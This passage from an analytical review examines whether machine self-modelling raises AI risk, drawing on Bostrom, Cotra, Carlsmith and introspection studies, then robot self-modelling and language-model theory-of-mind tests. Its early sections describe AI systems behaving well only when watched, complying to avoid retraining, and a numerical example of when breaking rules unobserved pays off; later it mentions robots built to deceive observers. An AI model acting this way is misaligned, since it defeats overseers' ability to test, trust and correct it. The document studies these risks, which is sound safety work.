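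Premise 3 concerns a system that could work out such a trick in advance. Ngo and colleagues expect a model with high situational awareness to predict how people will respond to its behaviour in a range of situations, including what its supervisors are looking for and what would displease them. It could then behave as intended most of the time and exploit flaws in its training only where it predicted that nobody would notice. Supervisors who penalised the misbehaviour they caught would find it hard to tell whether the model had improved or had learned which misbehaviour they miss.

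*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) distinguishes knowing how people evaluate language models from using that knowledge to behave differently when being evaluated oneself. Even a system that has read every paper on AI testing needs some kind of self-model to connect those facts to its own case.

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes the strategic behaviour that could follow. In its scenario, developers test an AI in a closed environment and let it out because it behaves better as it becomes smarter. But an AI with goals of its own would have reason to cooperate while people could stop it, and to strike once they couldn't. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn and warns against interpreting it too narrowly. For example, an AI might malfunction in a reassuring way and let its developers shut it down,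 so that they would draw the wrong lesson and put more trust in a successor with similar goals. Such plans depend on predicting what people will conclude, so they presuppose premise 3, although Bostrom doesn't mention self-models in this passage.

In *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Cotra (2023) used two hypothetical results to argue that situational awareness would make safety tests hard to interpret. Suppose that larger models need fewer examples before they stop flattering users. They may be more inclined to behave well, or they may be quicker to work out what the developers want to see. Or suppose that developers train a model using twenty-minute reviews of its code, and then a ten-hour review by an expert finds nothing wrong. The model may have stopped inserting bugs, or it may have worked out how thorough the best available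 review is and started inserting only bugs that such a review would miss.

The same concern appears in work from the engineering of hazardous systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists an AI's model of its human controller as a characteristic that can contribute to a loss of control. An AI with such a model might manipulate the information that reaches the controller. The danger is lower where the controller can still see what the AI is doing and correct it.

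Experimenters can test premise 3 by changing only a system's evidence about whether anyone is watching, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. The result is stronger evidence if they have not prompted the system to think about observation, and if it could not have answered by repeating training text about AI testing. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, found that the existing evidence is weak on this point. They rated the quality of 19 recent studies of properties relevant to loss of control, and judged situational awareness "weakly implausible". The most rigorous of the studies found evidence against it, and two positive ones could not distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text.

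The label describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Stricter scoring would change the label to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible". Uuk and colleagues considered only systems available up to mid-2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading models are now starting to reliably show instances of situational awareness.

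### Changing one's own states

Premise 4 moves from monitoring to control, but monitoring doesn't guarantee control. A man may know that he is nervous and still be unable to calm down. In the robot with two controllers, the supervising controller could act on what it had learned because it could alter the other's sensor data. Without that connection, it would have predicted the failures but could not have prevented them.

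Will Wright, who created the Sims computer games, went much further in 2010, when he told Scientific American that self-awareness in machines would be followed by self-improvement, and that generations of machines could then succeed one another within hours. But even a machine that understood its own construction perfectly would need an opportunity to alter itself and a way to know which alterations were improvements. To change its own weights, for example, a language model would need access to the computers that store them or to the training process.

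A model could exercise some control over itself without access to its weights. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models with introspection may reason more effectively about their own decisions. For example, a model that recognised its own uncertainty could check its answer before giving it. A model might also influence its future states through its developers. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes theoretical work on models that can reason about how developers train them. Such a model could choose its answers for their effect on later training. If it expected that refusing a request would lead its developers to retrain it, it might comply to avoid being changed. Protecting its dispositions in this way would require it to model both itself and its developers.

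Experimenters can test whether a model can control its internal states by telling it to maintain or suppress a particular state and then checking the recorded activations. This alone would not establish premise 4, because an instruction might change the activations without the model using a self-model. Experimenters would also need to find that models which predict their own states better can control them better.

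### A step or a slope

Writers have asserted premise 5 more often than they have argued for it. Wright told Scientific American that a machine able to design its own improvements would be on a "slippery slope", and that self-improvement would be the sign that things were getting interesting. He expected rapid change because the time between machine generations is short. That is a reason to fear rapid self-improvement, but it does not show that self-modelling itself causes a step in risk. In the same article, the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected machines to follow a path like that of human evolution, even though he thought they would eventually pass beyond human control.

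Recent statements are often no more specific. In April 2026, Michigan Public's *'Self-aware' robots can learn complex tasks by watching humans* reported on robot arms in Switzerland that copy tasks from people, using built-in knowledge of how their bodies can safely move. Susan Schneider, who studies artificial intelligence at Florida Atlantic University, said that this would raise "alarm bells" for any AI safety researcher. She warned that people might turn later versions into weapons. That risk is serious, but it doesn't require a robot that models its overseers, and it could grow gradually rather than appear at a threshold.

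*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) comes closer. Under the heading "The Capability Threshold for Strategic Deception", it says that strategic deception requires situational awareness, goal-directed behaviour and theory of mind, and becomes possible where they converge. But it also describes all three as increasingly present in leading models, and combining abilities that grow gradually does not by itself produce a sudden jump. If a deception succeeds only when three independent abilities all work, and each works half the time, it succeeds one time in eight. If each works nine times in ten, it succeeds nearly three times in four, so the increase is steep but smooth. *AI Awareness* (2025), a review, notes that dangerous abilities of this sort seem to grow together, which would make the increase steeper but still gradual.

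The ability itself might appear abruptly. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested introspection in six openly available models. Those with one billion weights performed at or below chance, while those with two to three billion did reliably better. Above that size, performance generally rose with the number of weights. Improving from chance to somewhat above it is a real change, but it falls far short of a sudden change in risk.

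Bostrom and Cotra's argument concerns conduct. Cotra denies that there is a sharp line at which a model becomes situationally aware, but she holds that the action that best serves a model's goal "might abruptly shift" when people can no longer correct it. The model may have had the necessary abilities for some time by then.

A gradual improvement in ability can also produce a jump in conduct while people's power stays the same. The following illustration uses invented numbers. An AI system works under a rule, and its overseers observe half of all cases. Breaking the rule gains the system 1 point in an unobserved case and costs it 9 points in an observed one, so a system that always broke the rule would lose 4 points per case on average. Suppose that the system can judge whether anyone is observing, and that its judgement is right with probability *q* in both kinds of case. If it breaks the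 rule only when it judges itself unobserved, each violation brings an average of

*q* × 1 − (1 − *q*) × 9 = 10*q* − 9

points. This is positive only if the judgement is right more than 90% of the time.

| Accuracy of the judgement | Average gain per violation | Most profitable policy | Violations in observed cases | Violations in unobserved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −1.0 | Always obey | 0% | 0% |
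| 89% | −0.1 | Always obey | 0% | 0% |
| 91% | +0.1 | Break the rule when apparently unobserved | 9% | 91% |
| 99% | +0.9 | Break the rule when apparently unobserved | 1% | 99% |

As accuracy rises from 89% to 91%, the ability hardly changes, but violations go from none to half of all cases. As accuracy rises further to 99%, the overseers see fewer violations, but the system behaves worse in unobserved cases. Anyone who started measuring at 91% would conclude that the system was becoming safer, which is the mistake that worries Cotra.

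The system also needs to know how good its own judgement is, which requires self-modelling. A system that was right 80% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 95% would start breaking the rule too early. It would lose a point per violation on average, and its overseers would catch it in a fifth of the cases they observed. A more accurate self-model would delay the misconduct until overseers were less likely to see it.

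But the jump depends on the system valuing the points, calculating well and treating all its judgements alike. If it could tell its confident judgements from its doubtful ones, it would break the rule only where it was more than 90% sure that nobody was observing. There might be a few such cases at first and more as its ability improved, so violations would increase gradually. The jump would also be smoother if the stakes varied from case to case.

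The threshold also does not correspond to any fixed level of self-modelling. If half of all cases are observed, the required accuracy is *c*/(*c* + *g*), where *g* is the gain and *c* is the cost. With a gain of 1, raising the cost from 9 to 99 therefore raises the threshold from 90% to 99%. If the cost stays at 9 but nine cases in ten are observed, the threshold is about 98.8%. The same reasoning applies to skills unrelated to self-knowledge, such as a burglar's ability to tell whether a house is empty.

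Researchers could look for a real step by testing many versions of one system under the same incentives and plotting violations against ability. They would have to observe some of the tests secretly, because what matters is how the system behaves when it thinks it is unobserved. A sudden rise in violations without a comparable jump in ability would support premise 5, and a steady rise would count against it.

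### Objections and replies

One objection is that self-awareness comes in degrees, as Lipson says, so there can be no threshold to cross. Ngo and colleagues likewise place situational awareness on a spectrum. This is a good reason not to expect a machine to become self-aware at a single moment, but the illustration shows that behaviour can change suddenly while the ability behind it grows smoothly. This reply also limits the threshold claim, because if the sudden change depends on the incentives and oversight around a system, developers could not identify the threshold by testing self-modelling alone.

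A stronger objection is that an ability does no harm without a motive. A system might foresee every reaction of its overseers and use that knowledge only to be more helpful to them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI poses the dangers they describe only if it has intelligence, the means to act and goals of its own, and that removing any one of these would prevent most of the ways people might lose control. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities, but have no persistent goals or built-in situational awareness.

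The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also treats self-knowledge as only one requirement among several. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he argues that an AI that plans to take over must know enough about its situation to consider the plan, and be coherent enough to carry it out without dropping it for a conflicting priority. His *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers a model with coherent goals, situational awareness and somewhat better than human ability. Carlsmith takes the danger very seriously, but he put the probability at only about 25% that such a model, if trained with the basic methods of the time, would perform well in training largely as a strategy for gaining power later.

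Defenders of the argument can reply that developers are supplying the motives. Bengio and colleagues point out that a base model is not goal-directed, but that post-training typically makes it so, and that suitable software can make even a base model pursue a goal. They admit that a user could turn the Scientist AI they propose into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and carrying out the answers. Keeping a capable system free of goals would therefore take continuing effort from everyone who used it.

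*AI Awareness* adds that a system with a flawed self-model could make a bad decision without malice. But a better self-model would remedy that danger, so this point, if anything, weakens the threshold claim. The motive objection does expose a gap in the argument, because none of the five premises is about goals. In the illustration, the system breaks the rule only because it values the points. The argument therefore needs a sixth premise, that systems with these abilities will also have goals that their overseers' corrections would frustrate.

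Finally, self-models could make AI systems safer. For example, Rao notes that the researchers could see the model that the robot arm had learned of its whole body, so if it showed the arm as shorter than it was, they could intervene before the arm hit a bystander. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* proposes that a language model with reliable introspection could monitor itself and flag deceptive reasoning or misaligned goals before they did harm. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) expresses the hope that such a model could report what it doesn't know and describe internal objectives that people cannot otherwise see. Developers could also ask a model with an accurate self-model what it would do in a situation they didn't want to create, and correct it if they disliked the answer.

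Much of this literature warns about the same abilities. *Me, Myself, and π* also suggests that introspection could help a model infer when developers are evaluating it, or hide what it can do. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) says that techniques that enhance introspection might make a model's self-reports more convincing without making them more faithful. It recommends treating these reports only as an auxiliary signal in safety-critical settings. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes how to train models to report their internal signals faithfully, and acknowledges that anyone could reverse the training objective to make a model misreport them. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to prioritise tests of deceptive behaviour over tests that rely on self-reports.

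The engineers examined the robot arm's self-model directly, but a language model's account of itself is an output like any other, and training or a hidden goal may have shaped it. The safety benefits are therefore most secure where people can check the account against recorded activations or later behaviour. Where they cannot, punishing the lies they happen to detect may do harm. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) notes a long-standing concern that trying to prevent deception without addressing the underlying misalignment could backfire.

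Carlsmith and Cotra both suggest using the period before a model knows much about its situation. Carlsmith suggests that developers do more intensive adversarial training at that stage, searching for situations that make the model misbehave. Cotra suggests keeping some models at a low level of situational awareness and testing them while strategic behaviour is still implausible. Both proposals require developers to be able to measure how much a model knows about itself.

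## Experiments with robots and small networks

It is easiest to measure how much a machine knows about itself when the knowledge concerns its body, because researchers can compare the model with the real thing. Roboticists have done this for twenty years. Their machines differ, but the learning usually goes through the same steps:

1. The robot moves at random, which roboticists call motor babbling.
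2. It records each command along with what its sensors or cameras registered.
3. A learning algorithm fits a predictor to these records, and the researchers test it on movements that were not among them.
4. To carry out a task, the robot tries out possible movements on the predictor and performs the one with the best predicted result.
5. The robot keeps comparing predictions with results. If the error rises and stays high, its body has probably changed, so it collects new records and fits the predictor again.

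### The starfish and the arm

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Lipson, then at Cornell University, built a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. According to Scientific American, it began with some information about its motors and other parts but none about how they were arranged.

The robot performed a random action, and a search program then produced 15 candidate models of its body that might explain the sensor readings. Next, the program looked for the action for which the candidates' predictions differed most, and the robot performed it. Suppose half the candidates predict that raising a certain leg will tip the robot to the left, and the other half predict a tip to the right. Raising the leg gives evidence against half of them, whereas an action with the same predicted result for every candidate would not help the robot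 choose between them. After 16 rounds, the robot used the best candidate to find a way of moving forwards in simulation, and then walked.

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson ran this procedure 30 times and compared it with two versions in which the robot chose its actions at random. All three used 16 physical actions and about the same amount of computation. The robot found the right arrangement of its limbs more often when it chose actions by disagreement between its models. With random actions, updating the models after each action worked no better than updating them after all 16, so the gain came from choosing informative actions.

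When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model to show a shorter limb and developed a different gait. But the search after the damage could change only the sizes of the limbs, not their arrangement, so the researchers had already narrowed down what might be wrong. The robot also couldn't check its model against its real shape. Its best indication of the model's error was how much the candidate models disagreed, which correlated only moderately with the actual error (0.43, where 1 would be perfect). Lipson told Scientific American that the robot developed a "phantom limb" syndrome, in which its model included legs that it didn't have.

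The arm that Lipson and Kwiatkowski presented in 2019 used a neural network as its self-model in place of explicit candidate bodies. Evarts reports that after less than 35 hours of training, the network's predictions matched the physical arm to within about four centimetres. The researchers then had the arm pick up objects and drop them into a container. It succeeded every time when it could correct its position between steps, but only 44% of the time when it had to rely on the self-model for the whole movement without feedback, as one would expect if small errors accumulate.

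To simulate damage, Lipson and Kwiatkowski replaced one part of the arm with a deformed, 3D-printed version. The arm detected the change, retrained its self-model and resumed the task with little loss of performance. The self-model contained nothing about the task itself, since the researchers chose what the arm should pick up and where to put it.

### Learning a body from pictures

Chen and colleagues extended the method from the hand to the whole body. Their network takes a point in space **X** and a set of joint angles **A**, and computes the distance *d* from that point to the surface of the robot:

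*d* = *F*(*C*(**X**), *K*(**A**))

Here *C* is a small network that processes the point, *K* is another that processes the angles, and *F* combines their outputs. A *d* of zero means that, at those angles, the surface of the body would pass through the point. To touch a ball, the robot looks for joint angles that bring *d* close to zero at points on the ball, and to avoid a block, it rejects any movement that would do the same at points on the block.

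Five depth cameras recorded the real arm in 7,888 poses. Creative Machines Lab says the robot observed itself for about three hours, but Chen and colleagues report eight seconds per pose, which would add up to more than seventeen hours. The resulting model was accurate to about 1% of the arm's workspace. In simulation, the researchers gave the arm 100 problems in which it had to reach a ball without hitting a block. The planner found 95 paths that it predicted would be safe, and 92 of them were.

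Learning to model its whole body also helped the robot predict the position of its hand. Chen and colleagues kept the part of the network that processed joint angles, added two layers, and trained only those layers on the new task. The error was about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for a network of the same design that learned the task from scratch.

The model could also help diagnose a fault. After a single observation of the damaged arm, the program searched for the joint angles that best explained the camera images. When the researchers disconnected a motor, the inferred angle of that joint stayed near 90 degrees whatever the command, which pointed to a broken motor. When they attached a plastic stick, all the inferred angles matched the commands but the shape was wrong, which pointed to a change in the body's structure. Updating the model took 50 new observations and about eight minutes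 of further training. Chen and colleagues had limited the program to these two kinds of change, and it could not handle both at once.

In work published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025, Hu and colleagues replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera. They trained a network to predict the robot's silhouette in each pose by reducing the difference between the predicted and real silhouettes. A single fixed camera can provide information about the arm's three-dimensional shape because turning the arm in front of the camera has the same effect as moving the camera around the arm. They used 10,000 small images for training and validation, and another 2,000 for testing. On the test images, the network made smaller errors than a method that reused the training image with the most similar joint angles. After the researchers fitted a bent link to the arm, further training made the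 predictions match the arm again.

They say the method needs no prior knowledge of how the robot moves, but this is too strong, because they wrote the rotations of the first two of its four joints into the model. They also painted the arms black and blue, filmed them against a plain background, and could measure the accuracy of the predictions only in two dimensions. Such conditions matter, as Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, where blurred or noisy images degraded the robot's predictions of its shape, its planning and its recovery from damage. They restored most of the lost performance by cleaning up the images while preserving the robot's outline, and by separating the robot from cluttered backgrounds.

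Most of this work concerns rigid arms with four joints. Columbia Engineering compares the 2022 robot's four independent movements with the hundreds available to a human body, and reports that the researchers were working on a robot with twelve. Other researchers have moved to soft robots, whose shape is much harder to describe with equations. MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself* describes a soft hand with no sensors that learns from a single camera how its body responds to commands. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) applies self-modelling to soft mechanisms, which may be easier to damage than conventional ones. It notes that self-modelling needs a lot of data but can handle very large changes, whereas methods that adjust the controller directly often assume that the damaged robot still moves much as it did before. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (2026), the robot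 learns the screw axes of its movements, which are the lines around and along which its parts move, and so its self-model is closer to an engineer's equations.

These projects have made body models easier to learn, more precise and usable on more kinds of robot. All the models still predict only where the body is or how it moves, not what the robot will decide to do.

### A controller that models another controller

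The second controller in Zagal and Lipson's two-controller robot predicted decisions by modelling how the first controller chased and avoided coloured dots. The procedure was much like modelling a body, with the first controller's choices in place of the arm's movements. The second controller could have learned the same thing about a controller in another robot if it could observe that controller and its rewards. Its position was special because it could alter what the first controller saw. The second controller had no model of its own processing, so the robot as a whole modelled only part of what determined its behaviour.

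The repair was also unusually simple, because making red dots look blue and blue dots look red exactly undoes a swap of the two rewards. The second controller could therefore succeed without a model of why the first one behaved as it did. A harder test would use a rule change that no relabelling of the inputs could undo, such as rewarding the robot for alternating between colours. The second controller would then have to change how the first one made its choices.

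Lipson's group even applied the idea of a self-image to a model bridge with sensors that monitored vibrations across its frame. Lipson told Scientific American that, in simulations, the bridge could detect weakened joints much sooner than conventional engineering methods could. If a bridge can have a self-model, having one is not evidence of thought.

### Networks that predict their own activations

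Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, dispensed with the body altogether. They trained small networks to do an ordinary task, such as recognising a handwritten digit, and at the same time to predict some of their own activations. The networks had to reduce a combined error:

*L* = *w*꜀ *L*꜀ + (*w*ₛ / *n*) Σ(*âᵢ* − *aᵢ*)²

The first term is the error on the digits. The second compares the network's predictions *âᵢ* with its *n* actual activations *aᵢ*. The weights *w*꜀ and *w*ₛ set how much each task counts.

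In most prediction tasks the target is fixed, but here the network's weights determine both the predictions and the activations being predicted. Training can therefore reduce the error either by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict. Activations that were the same for every input would be perfectly predictable but useless for telling a 3 from an 8, and the first term prevents the network from reaching that point.

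Premakumar and colleagues expected this pressure to simplify the networks, and measured simplicity in two ways. One was the spread of the weights in the final layer, since a network with many weights near zero makes little use of some of its inputs. The other was the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT, which estimates how many dimensions the network effectively uses. The volume of nearby weight settings whose error is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the RLCT. When λ is small, many settings work almost equally well, so the task determines fewer features of the network.

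Both measures fell when the networks predicted themselves, and this held for handwritten digits, photographs of objects, and film reviews classified as positive or negative. Giving the self-prediction task more weight usually strengthened the effect, but in the two smallest digit networks, too much weight stopped them from learning the digits properly. Accuracy on the main task mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, though it rose a little on the film reviews.

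Learning to predict itself therefore changed the network, whereas a robot's model of its body doesn't change its arm. But the self-knowledge was shallow. In the digit and film-review networks, the final layer received the activations it had to predict as input, so it could in principle have copied them. The networks also didn't use their predictions for anything. They never needed the self-predicting outputs to classify an image, and Premakumar and colleagues removed those outputs before measuring complexity. The researchers also compared these networks only with networks that had no second task, so part of the simplification might have come from having any second task.

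*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) makes controlled changes to a network's structure and trains the network to predict how each change affects its functioning. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks already make such changes to find out what the parts do, but normally only the researchers learn from the results. Here the results train the network's own self-model, much as the starfish robot learned from its own actions. This is a more demanding test than predicting present activations, because a network cannot copy the effect of a change that nobody has made yet.

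### Agents with a model of their own attention

An attention schema is useful only if the system can use it to direct its attention. In an artificial network, attention usually means a set of weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next step. Researchers have given agents a second network that predicts these weights, to see whether Graziano's theory works in practice. The theory holds that the same machinery tracks a person's own attention and other people's.

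Wilterson and Graziano's 2021 experiment concerned a different kind of attention, a visual spotlight that the agent had to move to track and catch a ball in noisy surroundings. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) reports that these agents needed an attention schema to control where they attended. In its own experiments, an agent with additional network resources could develop a schema there, so researchers do not have to build one in. The schema helped more at intermediate levels of noise. It also helped more when the agent could not easily infer the state of its attention from what it was attending to. This last result fits Wentworth's objection to the good regulator theorem: a controller that can observe what it controls has little need to reconstruct it.

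Several groups then tested the social half of the theory. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) trained groups of agents by reinforcement learning and compared different ways of connecting attention to a model of that attention, or schema. The agents did best when the schema had a memory and controlled attention from within, though the researchers call these results preliminary.

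*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that agents with an attention schema were more accurate at categorising the attention of other agents. Their own attention also became easier for other agents to categorise. When two agents had to predict each other to paint a scene together, adding a schema improved their joint performance. The schema improved performance only on tasks that involved the attention of other agents.

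The first result is some of the best evidence from small networks that modelling oneself and modelling others use shared mechanisms. The second supports an idea that Premakumar and colleagues had proposed but not tested, that a system which learns to predict itself also becomes easier for others to predict. But attention is only one internal process, far simpler than a belief or a plan, and the agents were similar to one another. An agent whose attention worked quite differently from the others' might gain much less from modelling its own.

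### Robots that predict other robots

The robot that laid a trap for another only had to extend the other's path, so it didn't need a self-model. Chen, Carl Vondrick and Lipson did something similar with images in 2021. According to *ToP-ToM* (2023), one robot looked for food among obstacles while an observer watched and predicted its path, and the researchers compared the prediction with the path the robot took.

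Here too the observer could succeed by learning a habit, such as heading for food. To show more, it would have to succeed where the usual habit and the other robot's information point to different paths.

Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, starts instead from a robot's ability to simulate itself. He gave robots what he calls a consequence engine, a simulator that contains the robot and its surroundings. Before acting, the robot simulates each possible next action, including how nearby robots would move, and rejects actions with bad consequences. In one experiment, a robot with this engine had to travel down a corridor among five others that could only avoid obstacles. The robot updated its model every half second. Its route was slightly longer, but the chance that another robot would come within its safety distance fell to zero.

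Winfield and his colleagues then had two robots with consequence engines approach each other head-on. In four of five runs they passed without trouble. In the fifth, each predicted that the other would go straight on, both turned into each other's path at the same moment, and they shuffled about like two people meeting on a pavement before getting past. Each robot modelled the other as a simple moving object, not as a robot that was also predicting. Winfield suggests that the mix-up demonstrates false beliefs. It does in a loose sense, since each robot acted on a wrong prediction, but neither recognised that the other's belief was false, as the Sally-Anne task requires.

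In a further experiment, a robot with the engine tried to keep other robots, standing in for people, away from danger. It could call out "danger!" to another robot. If that robot replied that it understood, the first robot switched from treating it as irresponsible to treating it as responsible, and left it alone. The researchers had supplied the two labels, so the robot was choosing between ready-made models of the other. When two robots headed for danger at once, it had no rule for choosing between them. In three of five trials it set off towards one and then changed course to save the other. It recalculated the consequences about once a second and had nothing to make it stick to its first decision.

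The imitation experiment by Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield comes closest to using a self-model to understand someone else. A robot watched another reach a goal and then worked out what it would have done in the same position. If the other robot took a detour when the direct route was open, the observer inferred that the detour was part of the goal and copied it. If an obstacle had forced the detour, the observer went straight to the goal. This implements simulation theory, and it goes beyond predicting a path because the observer draws different conclusions from the same detour in different circumstances. The method relied on the two robots having the same design and a small set of possible goals. Winfield acknowledges that his models fall far short of a full theory of mind and that none of his robots would pass Premack and Woodruff's tests.

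He also proposes, as a thought experiment, that a care robot could use its simulator to explain itself. If its owner asked "what would you do if I fell down?", the robot would simulate the fall and describe the action it chose in the simulation. The answer would then come from the process that selects its actions, which distinguishes a faithful self-report from a confabulation. The answer could still be wrong if the simulation left out something important about the fall.

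The same simulators can be used to deceive. Winfield reports that he and Vanderelst found it surprisingly easy to turn an ethical robot into a deceptive one. He also describes a robot built by Gray and Breazeal that simulated how a person would perceive its actions, and chose actions that would mislead the person about what it was doing. In both cases the engineers gave the robot the aim of deceiving. The experiments show that fairly simple machines can plan actions according to what an observer will believe, but not that a machine would develop the aim of deceiving by learning to model itself.

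### Learning to model unfamiliar agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) describe ToMnet, a network that observes many artificial agents moving about a simple grid and must predict the behaviour of agents it has not encountered before. The agents collect coloured squares and differ in their preferences (*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, 2023). ToMnet uses an agent's past movements to produce lists of numbers that represent the agent's character and mental state. From these and the current scene, it estimates the probability of each possible next move. This is meta-learning, or learning how to learn, because ToMnet acquires a general method for modelling new agents.

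Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on agents that moved at random, agents that followed fixed algorithms and agents trained by reinforcement learning. They report that it learned to model all three and passed Sally-Anne-type tests. This is better evidence than the trap, because such a test requires the network to predict what an agent will do when the agent's information is out of date. But ToMnet had learned from many agents in very simple worlds, and a statistical rule such as "agents that have not seen a change act as if it had not happened" might be enough to pass. The result does not show that the network could make such predictions about a person, or even about an agent outside the grid.

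ToMnet shows that a machine can learn to predict others without a model of itself, at least on a small scale. The design that Rabinowitz and colleagues describe builds its models only from the behaviour of other agents, although the review credits ToMnet with understanding its own mental state. Winfield counts it as an example of theory-theory because it learns rules about how agents behave and doesn't put itself in their place.

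Its designers deliberately left the agents' inner workings out of the model. *Theory of Machine Networks* (2018) quotes them as saying that such a model should make "little to no reference to the agents' true underlying structure", since people don't predict each other by estimating the activity of neurons. The paper suggests that representing the mechanism could support very strong predictions, and takes a first step by modelling complex but fully deterministic systems. Self-modelling involves the same choice, since a machine could represent either its typical behaviour or the process that produces it. Zagal and Lipson's robot modelled its behaviour, while a network that predicts its own activations models the process.

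### How far the step from body to mind has been shown

Lipson's hypothesis has two separate parts. The first is that a system can model bodies, controllers and other agents in the same way, by collecting records, fitting a predictor and checking the error. The experiments support this on a small scale. The second is that a machine makes progress towards modelling its mind by modelling its body. This part remains an analogy.

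Researchers could test the second part with the method that Chen and colleagues used for the hand. They would train a robot that had already learned a good model of its body to predict the choices of its own controller or of another robot. They would then compare it with an identical robot that learned to predict those choices from scratch. If the body model reduced the error, as it did for the position of the hand, there would be a connection between the two kinds of self-knowledge. None of the experiments described here makes this comparison. Vanderelst and Winfield's imitating robot reused its self-model to understand another robot, but that self-model was a simulator built by its designers, not a body model that the robot had learned.

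Prescott and colleagues describe an emerging view that a self consists of layered networks of predictive models, with the body at the lower levels and goals, memories and beliefs about oneself higher up. They present robots as a good way to test this view, but note that robots lack much of the sensing needed even for the bodily levels. Few robots have artificial skin, and there is little research on how robots could sense their internal condition, as an animal senses hunger or fatigue. A robot with these senses would have a richer body model, but its designers would still have to show that the model helped it predict its own decisions.

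## Tests of whether language models track other minds

ToMnet learned about other agents from their movements around a grid. Language models learn about people from text, and in much of that text people explain what other people think. The text also includes psychologists' theory-of-mind tests and their answers. So when a language model predicts that Sally will look in the basket, it may have worked out what Sally believes, or it may have reproduced the answer to a story that appears many times in its training text.

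### The first dispute

Michal Kosinski started the dispute by arguing that language models had become able to solve false-belief tasks simply by learning to predict text. As Keller and Eisenmann recount in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), he had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write forty new tasks, so that the models could not have memorised them. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. James Strachan and colleagues (2024) then compared GPT-4 with people on a much broader set of tests. It matched them on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony and other non-literal language.

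Many of Strachan's tests came from published work that was probably in GPT-4's training data. When Zhuang Chen and colleagues wrote a new set from scratch, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every kind of task.

Tomer Ullman made a more fundamental objection in 2023. In a classic task, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. The label is still wrong, but the person can now see the popcorn, so she has no false belief. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original task, often still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate. A model that based its answer on what the person could see should have changed that answer when the bag became transparent. Ullman concluded that these models probably had no theory of mind.

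Pi and colleagues replied in 2025 that many of these mistakes came from trouble understanding transparent bags rather than beliefs. A model that has only read about such bags may not work out that people can see into them, and many of the errors disappeared when the researchers stated this explicitly. Much as Zaitchik's photograph test did for Sally-Anne, their test separates difficulty with beliefs from difficulty with the rest of the story. But working out what someone can see is a large part of working out what she believes, so the hint gave the models part of the answer.

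SimpleToM, a test by Yuling Gu and colleagues (2024), also showed that models could infer what a person in a story believed yet fail to use that inference to predict what she would do. This is like saying that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, then expecting her to look for it in the box.

### What a right answer can show

In 2020 François Quesque and Yves Rossetti proposed two requirements for a test of theory of mind. The other person's mental state must differ from the test-taker's own, and a simpler process must not be enough to produce the right answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) takes up these requirements for language models. The Sally-Anne task easily meets the first requirement, but whether it meets the second depends on what the test-taker already knows.

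Training data can make a test unreliable even when nobody has published its exact wording. Kosinski's forty new stories used a familiar plot in which someone lacks a piece of information. De Haan and colleagues found that models' written reasoning sometimes identified the task as a classic false-belief test. A model that recognizes the test may still work out the answer properly, but it could also answer correctly by following the familiar pattern.

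A model might also predict people correctly without representing their beliefs. For example, it could name the first place in the story whenever the question contains the word "thinks". This rule passes the Sally-Anne task without any record of what the characters know. A model could instead follow the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. To apply this rule to an unfamiliar story, it has to track what each character saw, which is already a simple representation of what the character knows. Researchers can tell the two rules apart only by including stories in which the character sees the object being moved, where the first rule gives the wrong answer.

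Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Hu, Sosa and Ullman re-examined the tests for language models with this question in mind in 2025. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) point out in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* that the false-belief task has the same problem when people take it, because its results agree only to a limited extent with those of other tests of the same ability. Even a perfect score on the task would therefore not guarantee that a model could deal with people in other situations.

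Matthew Riemer and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual benchmarks are also broken because they test the wrong thing. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others think and do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to act sensibly on those predictions. A guest who knows that her friend hasn't heard about his surprise party, and still asks him what time it starts, has the literal kind but not the functional kind. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the strongest models match people on many literal tests but don't always act in line with their predictions.

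### Reasoning models and altered stories

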